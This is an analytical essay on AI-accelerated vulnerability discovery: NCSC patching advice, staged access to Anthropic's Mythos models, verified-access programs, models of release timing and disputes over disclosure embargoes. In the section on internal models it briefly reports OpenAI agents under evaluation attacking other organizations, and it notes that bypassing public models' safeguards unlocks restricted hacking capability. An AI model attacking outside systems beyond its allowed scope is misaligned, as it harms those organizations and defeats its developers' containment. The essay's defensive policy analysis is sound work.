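According to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*, the NCSC advised organizations to find the systems they expose to the internet and update those first, then cloud services, then internal machines. If they have capacity left after the exposed systems, they should turn to critical security systems. Updates for flaws already under attack should come sooner, particularly on exposed systems.

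This order is consistent with the ranking rule. Once a flaw is public, attackers are equally likely to know about it whichever machine it affects, but they can reach some machines more easily than others. A moderately harmful flaw on an exposed server can therefore deserve patching before a worse one deep inside the network.

Paganini (2026), in *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*, describes the NCSC's advice as "update by default", with exceptions for safety-critical systems. Automatic installation makes sense when one update contains many fixes. Firefox 150 contained hundreds, and ranking them would have wasted the time of anyone who could install them all at once. Safety-critical systems need more care because a faulty update could be dangerous.

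Where automatic updates aren't possible, the NCSC recommends a method such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). SSVC is a decision tree whose inputs include whether attackers are exploiting a flaw, how exposed the system is and what harm would follow. Unlike a CVSS base score, it accounts for an organization's circumstances.

CISA officials were considering cutting the average patching deadline for US federal agencies from three weeks to three days, according to a Reuters report cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust told the magazine that most companies scan for vulnerabilities weekly at best, and some only quarterly. With weekly scans, a three-day deadline could pass before anyone noticed that a machine needed the fix.

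Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, also warned that organizations can no longer safely assume attackers will be many months behind the leading models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. ASD noted that cheap open-weight models had reproduced many of Mythos's discoveries. Although testers often told the models where to look, later estimates of the lag support the warning.

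Some systems will never be fixed because their makers no longer support them. T then has no limit, so an attacker is likely to find even a flaw with a low discovery rate if the system stays in use long enough. The NCSC says organizations should replace these systems or bring them back into support, especially if they are exposed to the internet. In November the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations exposed, and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

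## Releasing vulnerability-finding models in stages

AI developers also influence which flaws get fixed first, because whoever receives a new model early can search their own code early. In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a few selected defenders, who search their software, fix the flaws they find and get the fixes installed. The developer then gives access to more defenders and eventually to the public, either because the most important fixes are in place or because rivals have nearly caught up and restricting access no longer protects anyone.

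The plan can fail if rivals catch up early, if an attacker gets hold of the model, or if defenders find flaws faster than they can fix them. Even when it works, everyone still waiting for access has to defend their software with weaker tools.

### Project Glasswing

The best-known example began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code. The twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, were mostly big American technology companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft. The bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation also took part, as did more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

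Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release equally capable models once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous output.

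Access then widened in steps:

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | The launch partners, some of which had already used the model for several weeks, and over 40 other organizations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers |
| 9 June | The public, to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking; existing partners moved to Mythos 5 |
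| 21 August | Business customers, who could have Mythos 5 scan their code but could not give it instructions |
| 6 October | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks, to Mythos 5.1 and other models |

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company chose the June group based on how much damage an attack could do. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

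In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Fable 5, a turnaround that Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also notes. The most likely explanation is that Fable 5 avoids the hardest part of the problem, telling a defender's request from an attacker's, by blocking security work that could serve either.

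The August step relied on a different idea, set out in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that most of the danger comes from people who can instruct the model directly. A customer who receives only a list of flaws and suggested fixes can't ask the model to write an attack. But an attacker could submit someone else's open-source code and use the list of flaws, so the arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

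The developer does not fully control the order of the stages. Sometime between June and August, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored Mythos 5 to some US organizations with the government's approval. Defenders who had planned their work around the model had to do without it in the meantime.

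### Access for verified users

Anthropic now runs most of this access through its Cyber Verification Program, which loosens the safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Checking flaws, analyzing malware, responding to attacks | No default limit | Two days |
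| Red Team Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but demand is causing delays |
| Specialized Access | Organizations | Authorized test attacks on systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None; the US government helps review applicants |

Project Glasswing's members move to Specialized Access without a new review for current models. Approval normally covers only an organization's own systems and independent bounty hunting, so a security firm needs separate permission to work for clients. Anthropic logs usage to detect misuse, with some exemptions. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier will require phishing-resistant logins and ban long-lived access keys, since anyone who stole a key would have the same access as its owner.

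Anthropic lists several reasons for refusing an organization access, including the risk that someone could force the organization to share it. Anthropic is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

The public and restricted versions now differ mainly in their safeguards; the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2, for example, are the same underlying model. With its safeguards off, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 81.3% on a test of rediscovering known flaws, more than the restricted Mythos 5.1 (78.3%). Anyone who gets around a public model's safeguards can therefore use capabilities that staged release was meant to restrict.

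OpenAI chose wider access from the start. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program gives users more powerful tools as they pass stricter checks. In April, users in the top tier got GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). OpenAI later recommended GPT-5.5 with trusted access as the starting point for most defenders. In its example, a verified user who asks for an exploit for a published flaw gets it, while an ordinary user is refused and offered a tool that detects vulnerable versions. OpenAI has since built a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, which appears in Anthropic's benchmark comparisons.

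By June the two companies' approaches had become more alike. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that the companies now help decide which defenders can use the best tools. It is unknown whether the checks keep attackers out. Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defenses and rated the evidence for access controls as weak, because nobody has measured their effect on misuse.

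### What the early partners found

In a May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within weeks. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

The participants reported these figures themselves, and the figures are for flaws found, not flaws fixed. There was also no comparison group, so the figures don't show how many flaws the same companies would have found with public models.

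Mosk supplies a comparison, with Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models since September 2025, so none could join Glasswing at any stage. The sample has 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese ones, from October 2025 to September 2026. Mosk's method, difference-in-differences, estimates how much more one group's disclosures grew than the other's:

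log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's general level + β × access

N is the number of flaws disclosed in a firm's products in a month, and access is 1 for a Glasswing firm that has the model and 0 otherwise. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at firms with access rose by about 120% relative to those at the Chinese firms.

This measures the effect of access only if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Mosk found no significant difference between their trends before the launch, and no effect when the same calculation used a pretend launch date a year earlier. High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, so the extra flaws weren't trivial. The median time from reserving a flaw's public record number to publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, which indicates that the firms weren't clearing out old reports.

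But the 120% figure probably overstates the model's contribution. The firms published about eight times as many flaws found by their own teams as before, but these made up only about a third of the increase, or two-fifths if flaws with no named finder are counted as the firms' own. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Some of those outsiders may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview. Better public models or the publicity may have drawn them to these firms' products.

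A comparison with 26 large non-Chinese firms, which resemble the Glasswing firms more closely, gives an increase of only about 40%. That estimate is borderline significant and covers the first two months, after which some of the 26 may have gained access themselves. The true effect could therefore be well below a doubling, though still large.

Disclosure counts are also a poor guide to how many flaws remain. A count can rise because a firm finds more flaws or because it publishes more of what it knows, and the count leaves out flaws still waiting for a fix. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, far fewer than the 10,000 severe flaws the partners reported finding.

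Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing flaws that the Zero Day Initiative reported to them. Mosk's estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%, but only for flaws fixed by the end of the study. The figures exclude any backlog of unfixed flaws, even one in the thousands, and don't measure when users installed the fixes.

The evidence is weakest on whether a head start prevents attacks, which is its purpose. The Glasswing firms had about four zero-days a month, meaning flaws that attackers were already using at publication, and that number did not change after the launch. Mosk points out that attackers had probably prepared most of the later attacks before the launch, so any benefit would take longer to appear. With so few cases, the study can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall.

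### When a delay is worth its cost

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to keep its model restricted to selected defenders for one more month. In that month, the defenders will install fixes for F flaws. If the developer widens access now, there is a chance ℓ that attackers get the model too. If they do, each of the F flaws has an extra chance a of being attacked before its fix arrives.

Waiting also has a price. Other defenders could have used the model to fix O flaws that month, and those fixes will now come a month later. Let b be the extra chance of an attack on each of those flaws because of the wait. If all the flaws are equally harmful, the extra month is worthwhile only if

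ℓ × a × F > b × O

The rates in the 1,000-flaw example suggest that a is about 8% and b is about 0.5%. Both estimates are too high because they assume every rediscovery leads to an attack, but the comparison depends only on their ratio. If the selected defenders would fix 100 flaws in the month and the others 300, the right-hand side is 1.5 expected attacks.

If the developer released the model to everyone without safeguards, attackers would certainly get it, so ℓ = 1, the left-hand side is 8, and the developer should wait. If only verified defenders got the model, with a 10% chance of a leak, the left-hand side would be 0.8 and the developer should widen access now. The two sides are equal when the chance of a leak is about 19%. A public release with safeguards falls between these cases, depending on how easily attackers can get around the safeguards.

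A good reason to delay a public release may not justify making other defenders wait for access. Glasswing's critics and supporters sometimes misunderstand each other because they are discussing different decisions.

Once rivals catch up, attackers can use a comparable model whatever the developer does. At that point a falls to zero, and further delay only hurts the defenders who lack access. The harm from making defenders wait rises even earlier. If a month's delay moves a fix from just before rivals catch up to just after, the flaw spends that month exposed to attackers with the better model, so b rises from 0.5% to about 8%. In the example, the expected number of attacks due to waiting rises from 1.5 to 24.

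The benefit of another month of restriction also depends on how many flaws defenders can fix in that time. Open-source maintainers have been fixing about three a day of the flaws Anthropic has reported, and 4,458 were still open in November. At that pace, they would fix about 90 more in a month, or 2% of the open reports, so paying more people to fix flaws would help more than extending the restriction.

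### Four months or eight

The lag matters more than it seems to, because fixes take time to reach users. If a group of defenders gets access w months after the launch, needs s months to get its first fixes installed and then completes C fixes a month, the number it completes before rivals catch up is

C × (L − w − s)

where L is the catch-up lag in months, and the number is zero if the bracket is negative. With 100 fixes a month and enough flaws to keep everyone busy, the results are:

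| Access begins | Four-month lag, s = 1 | Four-month lag, s = 3 | Eight-month lag, s = 1 | Eight-month lag, s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the launch | 300 | 100 | 700 | 500 |
| Two months later | 100 | 0 | 500 | 300 |
| Six months later | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the first fixes take three months, doubling the lag from four months to eight gives the launch group five times as many fixes in time. Defenders can't control the lag, but they can shorten their own delays. With a four-month lag, cutting the time to the first fixes, s, from three months to one triples the launch group's total.

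The later rows match Glasswing's June and October groups. If rivals needed four months to catch up, the June group had almost no time before attackers could have had a comparable model, and the October group started two months after that point. The October group would still have needed the model to defend itself against attackers with similar tools. Even with an eight-month lag, it would have had only two months to install fixes.

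Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months would have made this schedule look less risky. GLM-5.3's arrival in August suggests the forecast was too long, at least for some skills.

### Arguments over who should go first

Anthropic argues for restricting access because a model like Mythos Preview, without strong safeguards, would make it much cheaper and easier for almost anyone to exploit flawed software. Early access lets the makers of the most widely used programs act before that happens.

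Some critics doubt that the restriction withholds much. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and David Lie note that AISLE reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with small public models. However, AISLE had shown those models the faulty code. Mozilla's results suggest a real difference between models. It found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview as in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, though it may also have searched harder.

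The critics are right that public models find many vulnerabilities. Anthropic says customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Restricting a stronger model does not stop attackers from using public models to find flaws like those.

Schneier and Lie also object that a private company is deciding alone whose infrastructure to defend first. They think it is sensible to start with the largest software makers, but worry about industrial controls, medical devices and regional banking software. Mythos probably does worse on such unfamiliar code by itself, but an attacker who knows the field could guide it. Schneier and Lie want access for academic researchers and specialists in those fields, independent audits, and published error rates.

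A reader of their essay replied that wider access also adds risk, for instance if professors share the model with students. In the inequality, each new group raises ℓ as well as O. Specialists in neglected software seem to offer a good tradeoff between the two, because few others are searching that software and a small number of verified users could search much of it.

A strong argument for choosing large firms is that one fix in Windows or Chrome protects a huge number of people. Mosk's finding that bounty hunters moved on to other companies' code suggests that some of the benefit spread further, but those bounty hunters were using older tools.

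The exclusion of Chinese and Russian firms is harder to assess. It reduces the risk that a hostile government gets the model, but people in many countries use Chinese products. Mosk notes that the flaws attackers exploit in these products are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals link into large networks of infected devices. Criminals can use these networks to attack people anywhere, so leaving the devices unfixed also hurts people outside China.

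Another proposal is to give open-source maintainers access before other groups. They can fix what they find without persuading anyone else, and Lbath and colleagues conclude that AI discovery helps most where the fix is made. Individual maintainers can now apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and Anthropic said in June that maintainers of critical projects would be among its priorities.

But a model doesn't give volunteer maintainers more free time. Anthropic's $35 million open-source fund, announced in August, provides credits for using Claude, while Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review and fixes than on finding more bugs. Early access would help maintainers most if the model also wrote fixes they could trust. OpenAI's Defense Factory, a system for selected partners, comes close to that, with only 0.53% of its fixes later withdrawn. However, OpenAI reported this figure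 itself, and a volunteer project may lack the tests that make such a low rate possible.

### Keeping stronger models inside the company

A developer can also keep its strongest models for its own use, which amounts to a first stage with no planned end. This prevents customers from misusing the models and rivals from training on their answers. The company could still search other people's software and report the flaws, but maintainers already can't keep up with the reports they receive. Defenders also couldn't practice with such a model before a rival released one.

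Keeping a model internal removes the risk from customers, but the developer still has to be able to contain the model. The OpenAI agents that attacked other organizations in July were still under evaluation, and Lbath and colleagues cite reports of similar events involving models from Anthropic and Meta, some of them during the companies' own use. Someone could also steal an unreleased model.

### Deciding when to widen access

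A developer could wait until defenders have fixed a set share of the critical flaws, say 80%. This ties the restriction to its purpose, but the share depends heavily on which flaws the developer counts. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws of that severity, and including those lowers the share to under 6%.

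The share also leaves out flaws that nobody has found and doesn't measure whether users have installed the fixes. Defenders might fix the easy flaws and leave the dangerous ones. An equally serious problem is that waiting for a high share can take too long. By November, maintainers had fixed only 12% of all the flaws reported to them, so a developer waiting for 80% would have kept the model from other defenders long after rivals caught up.

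A rival's release is easier to observe. It should end any restriction on verified defenders, but it comes too late to be the only signal. If fixes take three months to reach users, defenders need access at least three months before the rival's model appears. Benchmarks can also make a rival look closer than it is, as GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym did. A government with a comparable model may never announce it. A developer that sells access also has a financial reason to declare that a rival has caught up.

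Duplicate reports can give an earlier warning that a developer is losing its exclusive knowledge, because they show that outsiders are finding flaws already on its private list. Anthropic is well placed to check for this. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding, which reveals nothing about the flaw but lets others confirm later what the company had found. By 2 November, the ledger on Anthropic's dashboard had 7,349 entries.

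Duplicates can also rise without any rival model improving, simply because more people are searching. Public vulnerability records credited 2.6 times as many different finders in the first ten months of 2026 as a year earlier. Partners with the same model will also find the same flaws, so expanding access could raise the count and seem to justify expanding it again. The count can also be misleadingly low, because faster fixes leave less time for a second report and attackers don't report what they find. The most useful measure would count only reports from people outside the program, as a share of the flaws still open each month.

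Since each signal can arrive late or not at all, a developer could set a date for each stage in advance and move it earlier if the signals arrive sooner. Verified defenders can get early dates because a mistake at that stage is partly reversible. Anthropic can withdraw a user's access to the Cyber Verification Program at any time, though it can't take back the flaws the user has already found.

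## Disclosure rules when others may find the same flaw

Anyone who finds a flaw, with or without early access to a model, has to decide how long to keep it private. Most professional finders follow coordinated disclosure. They give the software's maker a deadline and publish the flaw after that date, even if the maker hasn't fixed it.

### What a deadline trades off

A longer deadline gives the maker more time to write a fix that works and distributors more time to package it, but it also gives other people more time to find the flaw while users have no protection. Finders set deadlines because some makers would otherwise put off the work indefinitely. The threat to publish is credible only if finders carry it out, so they occasionally publish a flaw that nobody has fixed. This hurts the product's users but pushes other makers to work faster.

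Google's Project Zero gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it, or seven days if attackers are already using it. When a fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details. The Zero Day Initiative allows 120 days. Anthropic gives makers 90 days for flaws its models find, and normally waits about 45 days after a fix before publishing details. OpenAI's policy of June 2025 sets no fixed deadline by default, because the company expected AI to find more flaws and some of them to take longer to fix.

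Disclosure deadlines start on the day the maker receives the report. A confirmed flaw that the finder hasn't yet reported has no deadline, though other people can find it just as easily.

The risk of staying silent for 90 or 120 days depends on the rediscovery rate. With the rates from the 1,000-flaw example, the share of flaws that somebody else would find before the deadline is:

| Deadline | 0.059 a year | 1.08 a year | 2.5 a year |
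|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.4% | 23% | 46% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 30% | 56% |

If rediscovery is as rare as in the 0.059 column, an extra 30 days adds only half a percentage point to the chance of rediscovery, so the finder risks little by waiting. At the higher rates, a flaw can't be relied on to stay secret until either deadline. However, those rates come from Microsoft's fixes to Windows, and attackers would make only some of the discoveries.

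Frequent rediscovery is a good reason to fix flaws faster, but it does little to justify publishing them unfixed. Suppose the deadline passes and the maker needs another month. Even at a rediscovery rate of 1.08 a year, there is about an 8% chance that somebody else will find the flaw in that month, whereas publishing it reveals it to every attacker at once. Publication helps that product's users if attackers already have the flaw, or if users can protect themselves without a fix, for instance by turning off a feature.

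### Duplicate reports

In April 2026, maintainers began to say that rediscovery was no longer rare. Clemens Lang, who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote to a security mailing list on 29 April that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux kernel developer, replied the next day that kernel developers were getting duplicate reports within the few days it takes to merge a fix. Three weeks later, Alan Coopersmith of Oracle added that the developers of three DNS servers, which look up internet addresses, also seemed to doubt that embargoes were worthwhile for flaws found by AI.

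None of them gave a count. Calculating a rediscovery rate also requires the number of flaws that only one group reported, and a busy list will get many duplicates even if the rate is low. The kernel's private security list received five to ten reports a day by March, up from two or three a week two years earlier, according to the maintainer Willy Tarreau's figures in *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*, from Tom's Hardware. If only one report in ten repeated another, the list would still get a duplicate every day or two.

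Some duplicate reports also have little to do with embargoes. Tom's Hardware reports that kernel maintainers spend time directing people to fixes merged weeks earlier. People who report an already fixed flaw have probably searched an old version of the code. Private reporting adds to the duplicates because reporters can't see the list to check whether someone else has already reported the same flaw.

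The closest available count of rediscovered flaws is in the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Between 1 July and mid-October, PHP's security team published 15 vulnerability records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. That total doesn't give a rediscovery rate either, because it combines duplicates with worthless reports. Maintainers could provide the rate by publishing the share of valid flaws reported in a given period that a second group also reported before the fix.

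### PHP2Shell

The best-documented collision of 2026 was in PHP, which runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known. On 21 October, PHP's developers fixed two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The dates below come from the foundation, Moussouris's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026), GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), and a summary by CJ Moses, who heads a security division at Amazon. Times are in UTC.

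| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the underlying memory problem; the security team cannot agree on a fix |
| 30 July 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI program, Patch the Planet |
| 11 August | Calif reports that the problem lets an attacker run code; OpenAI reports the same root cause the same day |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports further ways to attack it |
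| 18 September | OpenAI reports more |
| 12 October | PHP reserves two CVE numbers for the flaws |
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy server records the first known attempt to exploit them |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers start to circulate online; PHP moves the release forward by a day; Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake |
| 21 October, 02:00–08:00 | Amazon's decoys record more attempts, apparently by several attackers |
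| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software distributor, publishes the fix early |
| 21 October, about 14:00 | PHP publishes the fixes and the flaws |
| 26 October | CISA adds the flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities |
| 28 October | GreyNoise, which also runs decoys, records its first successful break-in |

Lbath and colleagues describe this as three parties reporting the same flaw within six weeks. According to the foundation's dates, all three had reported it within 13 days, and the six-week figure also counts OpenAI's later additions. The three were not fully independent, because Calif was working in OpenAI's program, which had also directed it to PHP. Wiz is therefore the only clearly separate finder. As with Heartbleed, nobody outside the project reported the problem for a long time, and then several parties did within two weeks.

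The attempt on 17 October came on day 67 of a 71-day embargo. Moses thinks an attacker made it, because the traffic reached a decoy through an anonymizing network, but Amazon doesn't know how that person learned of the flaws. Somebody under the embargo may have leaked them, or the attacker may have found them independently. The attempt therefore shows that someone outside the embargo knew of the flaws, but it doesn't prove that an attacker rediscovered them.

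Moussouris, who runs a company that advises on vulnerability handling, argues that each additional finder makes a leak more likely. If every party to an embargo has a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.98^n

where n is the number of parties. It is about 10% for five parties and 45% for thirty. By this reckoning, an extra finder or two matters less than the many distributors who need the fix in advance.

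A hint that a flaw exists can also be enough for others to find it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that one of the researchers had mentioned a coming PHP bug and that Chainguard's team found the same bugs that night with a leading AI model. Chainguard also received the patch under the embargo, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the team achieved from the hint alone. Madhavapeddy had reported a similar result with a flaw in an OCaml library in August. Both cases cast doubt on Project Zero's practice, begun in July 2025, of naming the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw. The announcements include no technical details, but people with a capable model can learn from them where to search.

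Chainguard's early release led to a dispute over who may end an embargo. Lorenc said the company respects embargoes unless there is evidence of attacks, and that it published because attacks had begun. The PHP Foundation called the release a unilateral break of the embargo and said its team had found no working public exploit. Both could be right about the facts, since Amazon had recorded attempted attacks but did not know whether they would have worked on a real server. An embargo agreement could avoid such disputes by stating what evidence ends the embargo and who decides.

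Publication brought far more attacks. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the end of the day. But few seem to have succeeded. Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, reports that a firewall company protecting more than five million WordPress sites had blocked over 74,000 attempts by 22 October without seeing a confirmed break-in. GreyNoise had recorded about 209,000 attempts by 28 October and only two successes, both from one address, though some of its decoys may not have been vulnerable.

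The coordinated release probably helped, since most users could install a fix within a day of the leak. The flaws may also be hard to exploit reliably. But the release had drawbacks. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of websites went offline on 21 October. Poireault adds that versions before PHP 8.2 will never get an official fix, so publication left their users exposed as long as they keep those versions.

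Amazon concluded that organizations should install critical fixes on internet-facing systems within hours instead of the usual 7 or 30 days. But PHP's developers had known of the memory problem since 2024, and a decision then would probably have protected users better than any change to the last few days of the embargo. The foundation blames the delay on a staff shortage and a rule that the team had to agree unanimously.

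### The Linux kernel's rule

Linux developers have made the biggest change in response to duplicates. In early May 2026, Tarreau proposed documentation explaining which bugs count as security bugs. Automated tools were sending the private list many reports that belonged in the ordinary public process. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied on 6 May that developers should go further and treat any security bug found by AI as public. The rule was in the kernel's documentation by 17 May.

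Torvalds argued that a bug found with ordinary AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret, because anyone else can run the same tools. In the discussion archived by LKML, Kroah-Hartman agreed, citing the number of duplicates. He also claimed that the findings become public because AI companies train their models on the models' own output. That claim is too broad, because someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer doesn't send its output to anyone.

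The developers also had practical reasons for making reports public. A finder can check whether somebody else has already reported the same bug, and more people can work on the fix. According to the Linux kernel documentation, bugs handled by a small closed group are less likely to get the best fix, because fewer people test it or notice the legitimate uses it might break.

The rule is less drastic than it sounds. Finders must not publish a reproducer, a program that triggers the bug, and should mention only that they have one. Anyone unsure whether a bug is a security issue should still report it privately. Linux developers also never offered a delay of anything like 90 days. Even for secret bugs, they hold back a finished fix for at most seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases.

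But the documentation's rule is broader than Torvalds's argument for it. Torvalds was talking about standard tools and explicitly excluded special hardware and nation-state efforts. The rule covers every bug found with AI assistance, whether through a quick scan with a free model or weeks of searching with a restricted one.

Joshua Peisach, who objected on the mailing list, cited Dirty Frag as an example. An Amazon bulletin copied in *Severe/Critical Security Bulletins in the Last 7 Days* (2026) describes it as one of a group of Linux kernel flaws that let a user gain higher privileges. Peisach said that its embargo had reportedly failed and that the parties agreed to publish. The flaw then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub and got its own website before it had a fix or a CVE number. Peisach argued that this publicity brought the flaw to the attention of people who would never have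 looked for it.

Dirty Frag is an awkward test of the Linux rule. Somebody had already broken the embargo, so secrecy may no longer have been possible. The bug also got much more publicity than the rule allows, since a website named after a bug attracts far more attention than a report on a developers' mailing list without a reproducer. PHP2Shell is better evidence for Peisach's general point, because attempts to exploit it grew about a thousandfold after publication, even though some attackers already knew about it.

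Peisach also asked whether the rule could be temporary, since a program has a finite number of bugs. A temporary rule would make sense if AI searches found the easy bugs and duplicates became rare again. But developers keep adding code to Linux, and better models keep finding bugs that earlier ones missed, so duplicates could stay common for years.

### Whether secrecy still protects users

*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026) makes the most sweeping case against secrecy. Valsorda used to lead security for the programming language Go and told new team members that they owed prompt attention to anyone who reported a flaw privately, because that person offered a rare insight and kept it secret until the team had a fix. Valsorda now thinks that neither the insight nor the secrecy is worth much, because maintainers and attackers can all get similar findings from a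 language model, and that maintainers should therefore spend their time sorting findings, fixing flaws quickly and preventing new ones.

Valsorda expects open-weight models to catch up within one to three months, which is faster than any published estimate. Valsorda's claim about attackers is a more serious weakness, because they probably have as much trouble as defenders telling real flaws from false alarms. If so, confidentiality still matters, because attackers can use a public report that a maintainer has confirmed instead of sorting through hundreds of doubtful findings from their own models.

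Red Hat's *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (Fox, 2026) defends coordinated disclosure on the ground that speed cannot replace a process built on human trust. MuyLinux's Spanish article *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) makes the same case, saying that finding a flaw is only the first step. Experts still have to confirm it, judge its effect, write a reliable fix and tell operators what to do, and everyone involved needs time to prepare.

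This argument holds even if some attackers already know about the flaw. If one criminal group has found it, thousands of others may not have, and a coordinated release lets most users install the fix before those others start exploiting it. But the embargo must be short enough that few attackers find the flaw before the release, and Red Hat's argument doesn't establish whether it is.

People who defend embargoes also tend to receive early notice under them. Red Hat, for example, distributes Linux and receives fixes early. *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit* (Space Rogue, 2026) describes how Semgrep, the author's employer, used advance notice of a serious flaw in November to prepare protections for its customers. Another company then published about six hours early, before the fix. Users without such a supplier gain less from the advance notice,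 but the early publication harmed them too.

The overlap experiments don't fully support either side. In DeepBinary, only 23% of the distinct flaws turned up in more than one model's search. That fits poorly with Valsorda's view that language models find more or less the same bugs for everyone, and with a rule that treats every AI-found bug as public.

But each of those models searched only once, while a great many people search Linux, often with the same model. Duplicates can therefore be frequent in a popular program even if any two searches find few of the same bugs.

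A sensible rule would depend on how somebody found the flaw. If a cheap public model finds it in a popular program after a simple request, others will probably find it soon. If a restricted model found it after a long search of an obscure program, publication could give attackers a flaw they would not otherwise have had for months. The finder could help distinguish the two cases by running a few public models on the program, as when ranking flaws.

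### Comparing the options

Maintainers and finders have several ways to handle a flaw, and how well each works depends on how common collisions are:

| Option | If others rarely find the same flaw | If others often find it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline of 90 days | Allows a careful fix at little risk | Others know about many flaws before the fix |
| Shorter deadline after a duplicate | Rarely applies, so it costs little | Speeds up work on the easiest flaws to find, but may expire before the fix is ready |
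| Immediate public handling | Tells attackers about flaws they would have missed | Gives away less, reduces duplicate reports and may bring a faster fix |
| Quiet fixing | Slows down attackers who don't know which change matters | Users get no warning about a flaw that attackers already have |
| Shared register of hashed findings | Suggests that a finding is still exclusive | Shows which flaws to fix first |

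The case for a shorter deadline after a duplicate report is that the duplicate is evidence that the flaw is easy to find. In the mixture that fits RAND's data, 12% of flaws are easy, and others find each of them at a rate of 4 times a year, compared with 0.115 for the rest. If a second report arrives within 30 days, the chance that the flaw is an easy one rises from 12% to about 80%, and the chance that yet another party will find it in the remaining 60 days of a 90-day deadline is 39%. If no duplicate arrives in the first 30 days, the chance that another party will find the flaw in the remaining 60 is 6%.

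The size of this effect is uncertain. In the other mixture that fits RAND's data, 20% of flaws are rediscovered at a rate of 1 a year and the rest at 0.09 a year. With that mixture, the figures are 11% with a duplicate and 4% without one.

PHP2Shell shows the main drawback of shortening the deadline after a duplicate report. A 30-day limit starting with Wiz's report on 24 August would have forced publication in late September, before the flaws were fixed. They lay deep in PHP's memory management, and the developers needed until October to fix them, even with several people working full time. After a duplicate report, the maker should therefore prioritize the flaw and prepare temporary protections. Publishing an unfixed flaw makes sense only if the maker is not seriously trying to fix it.

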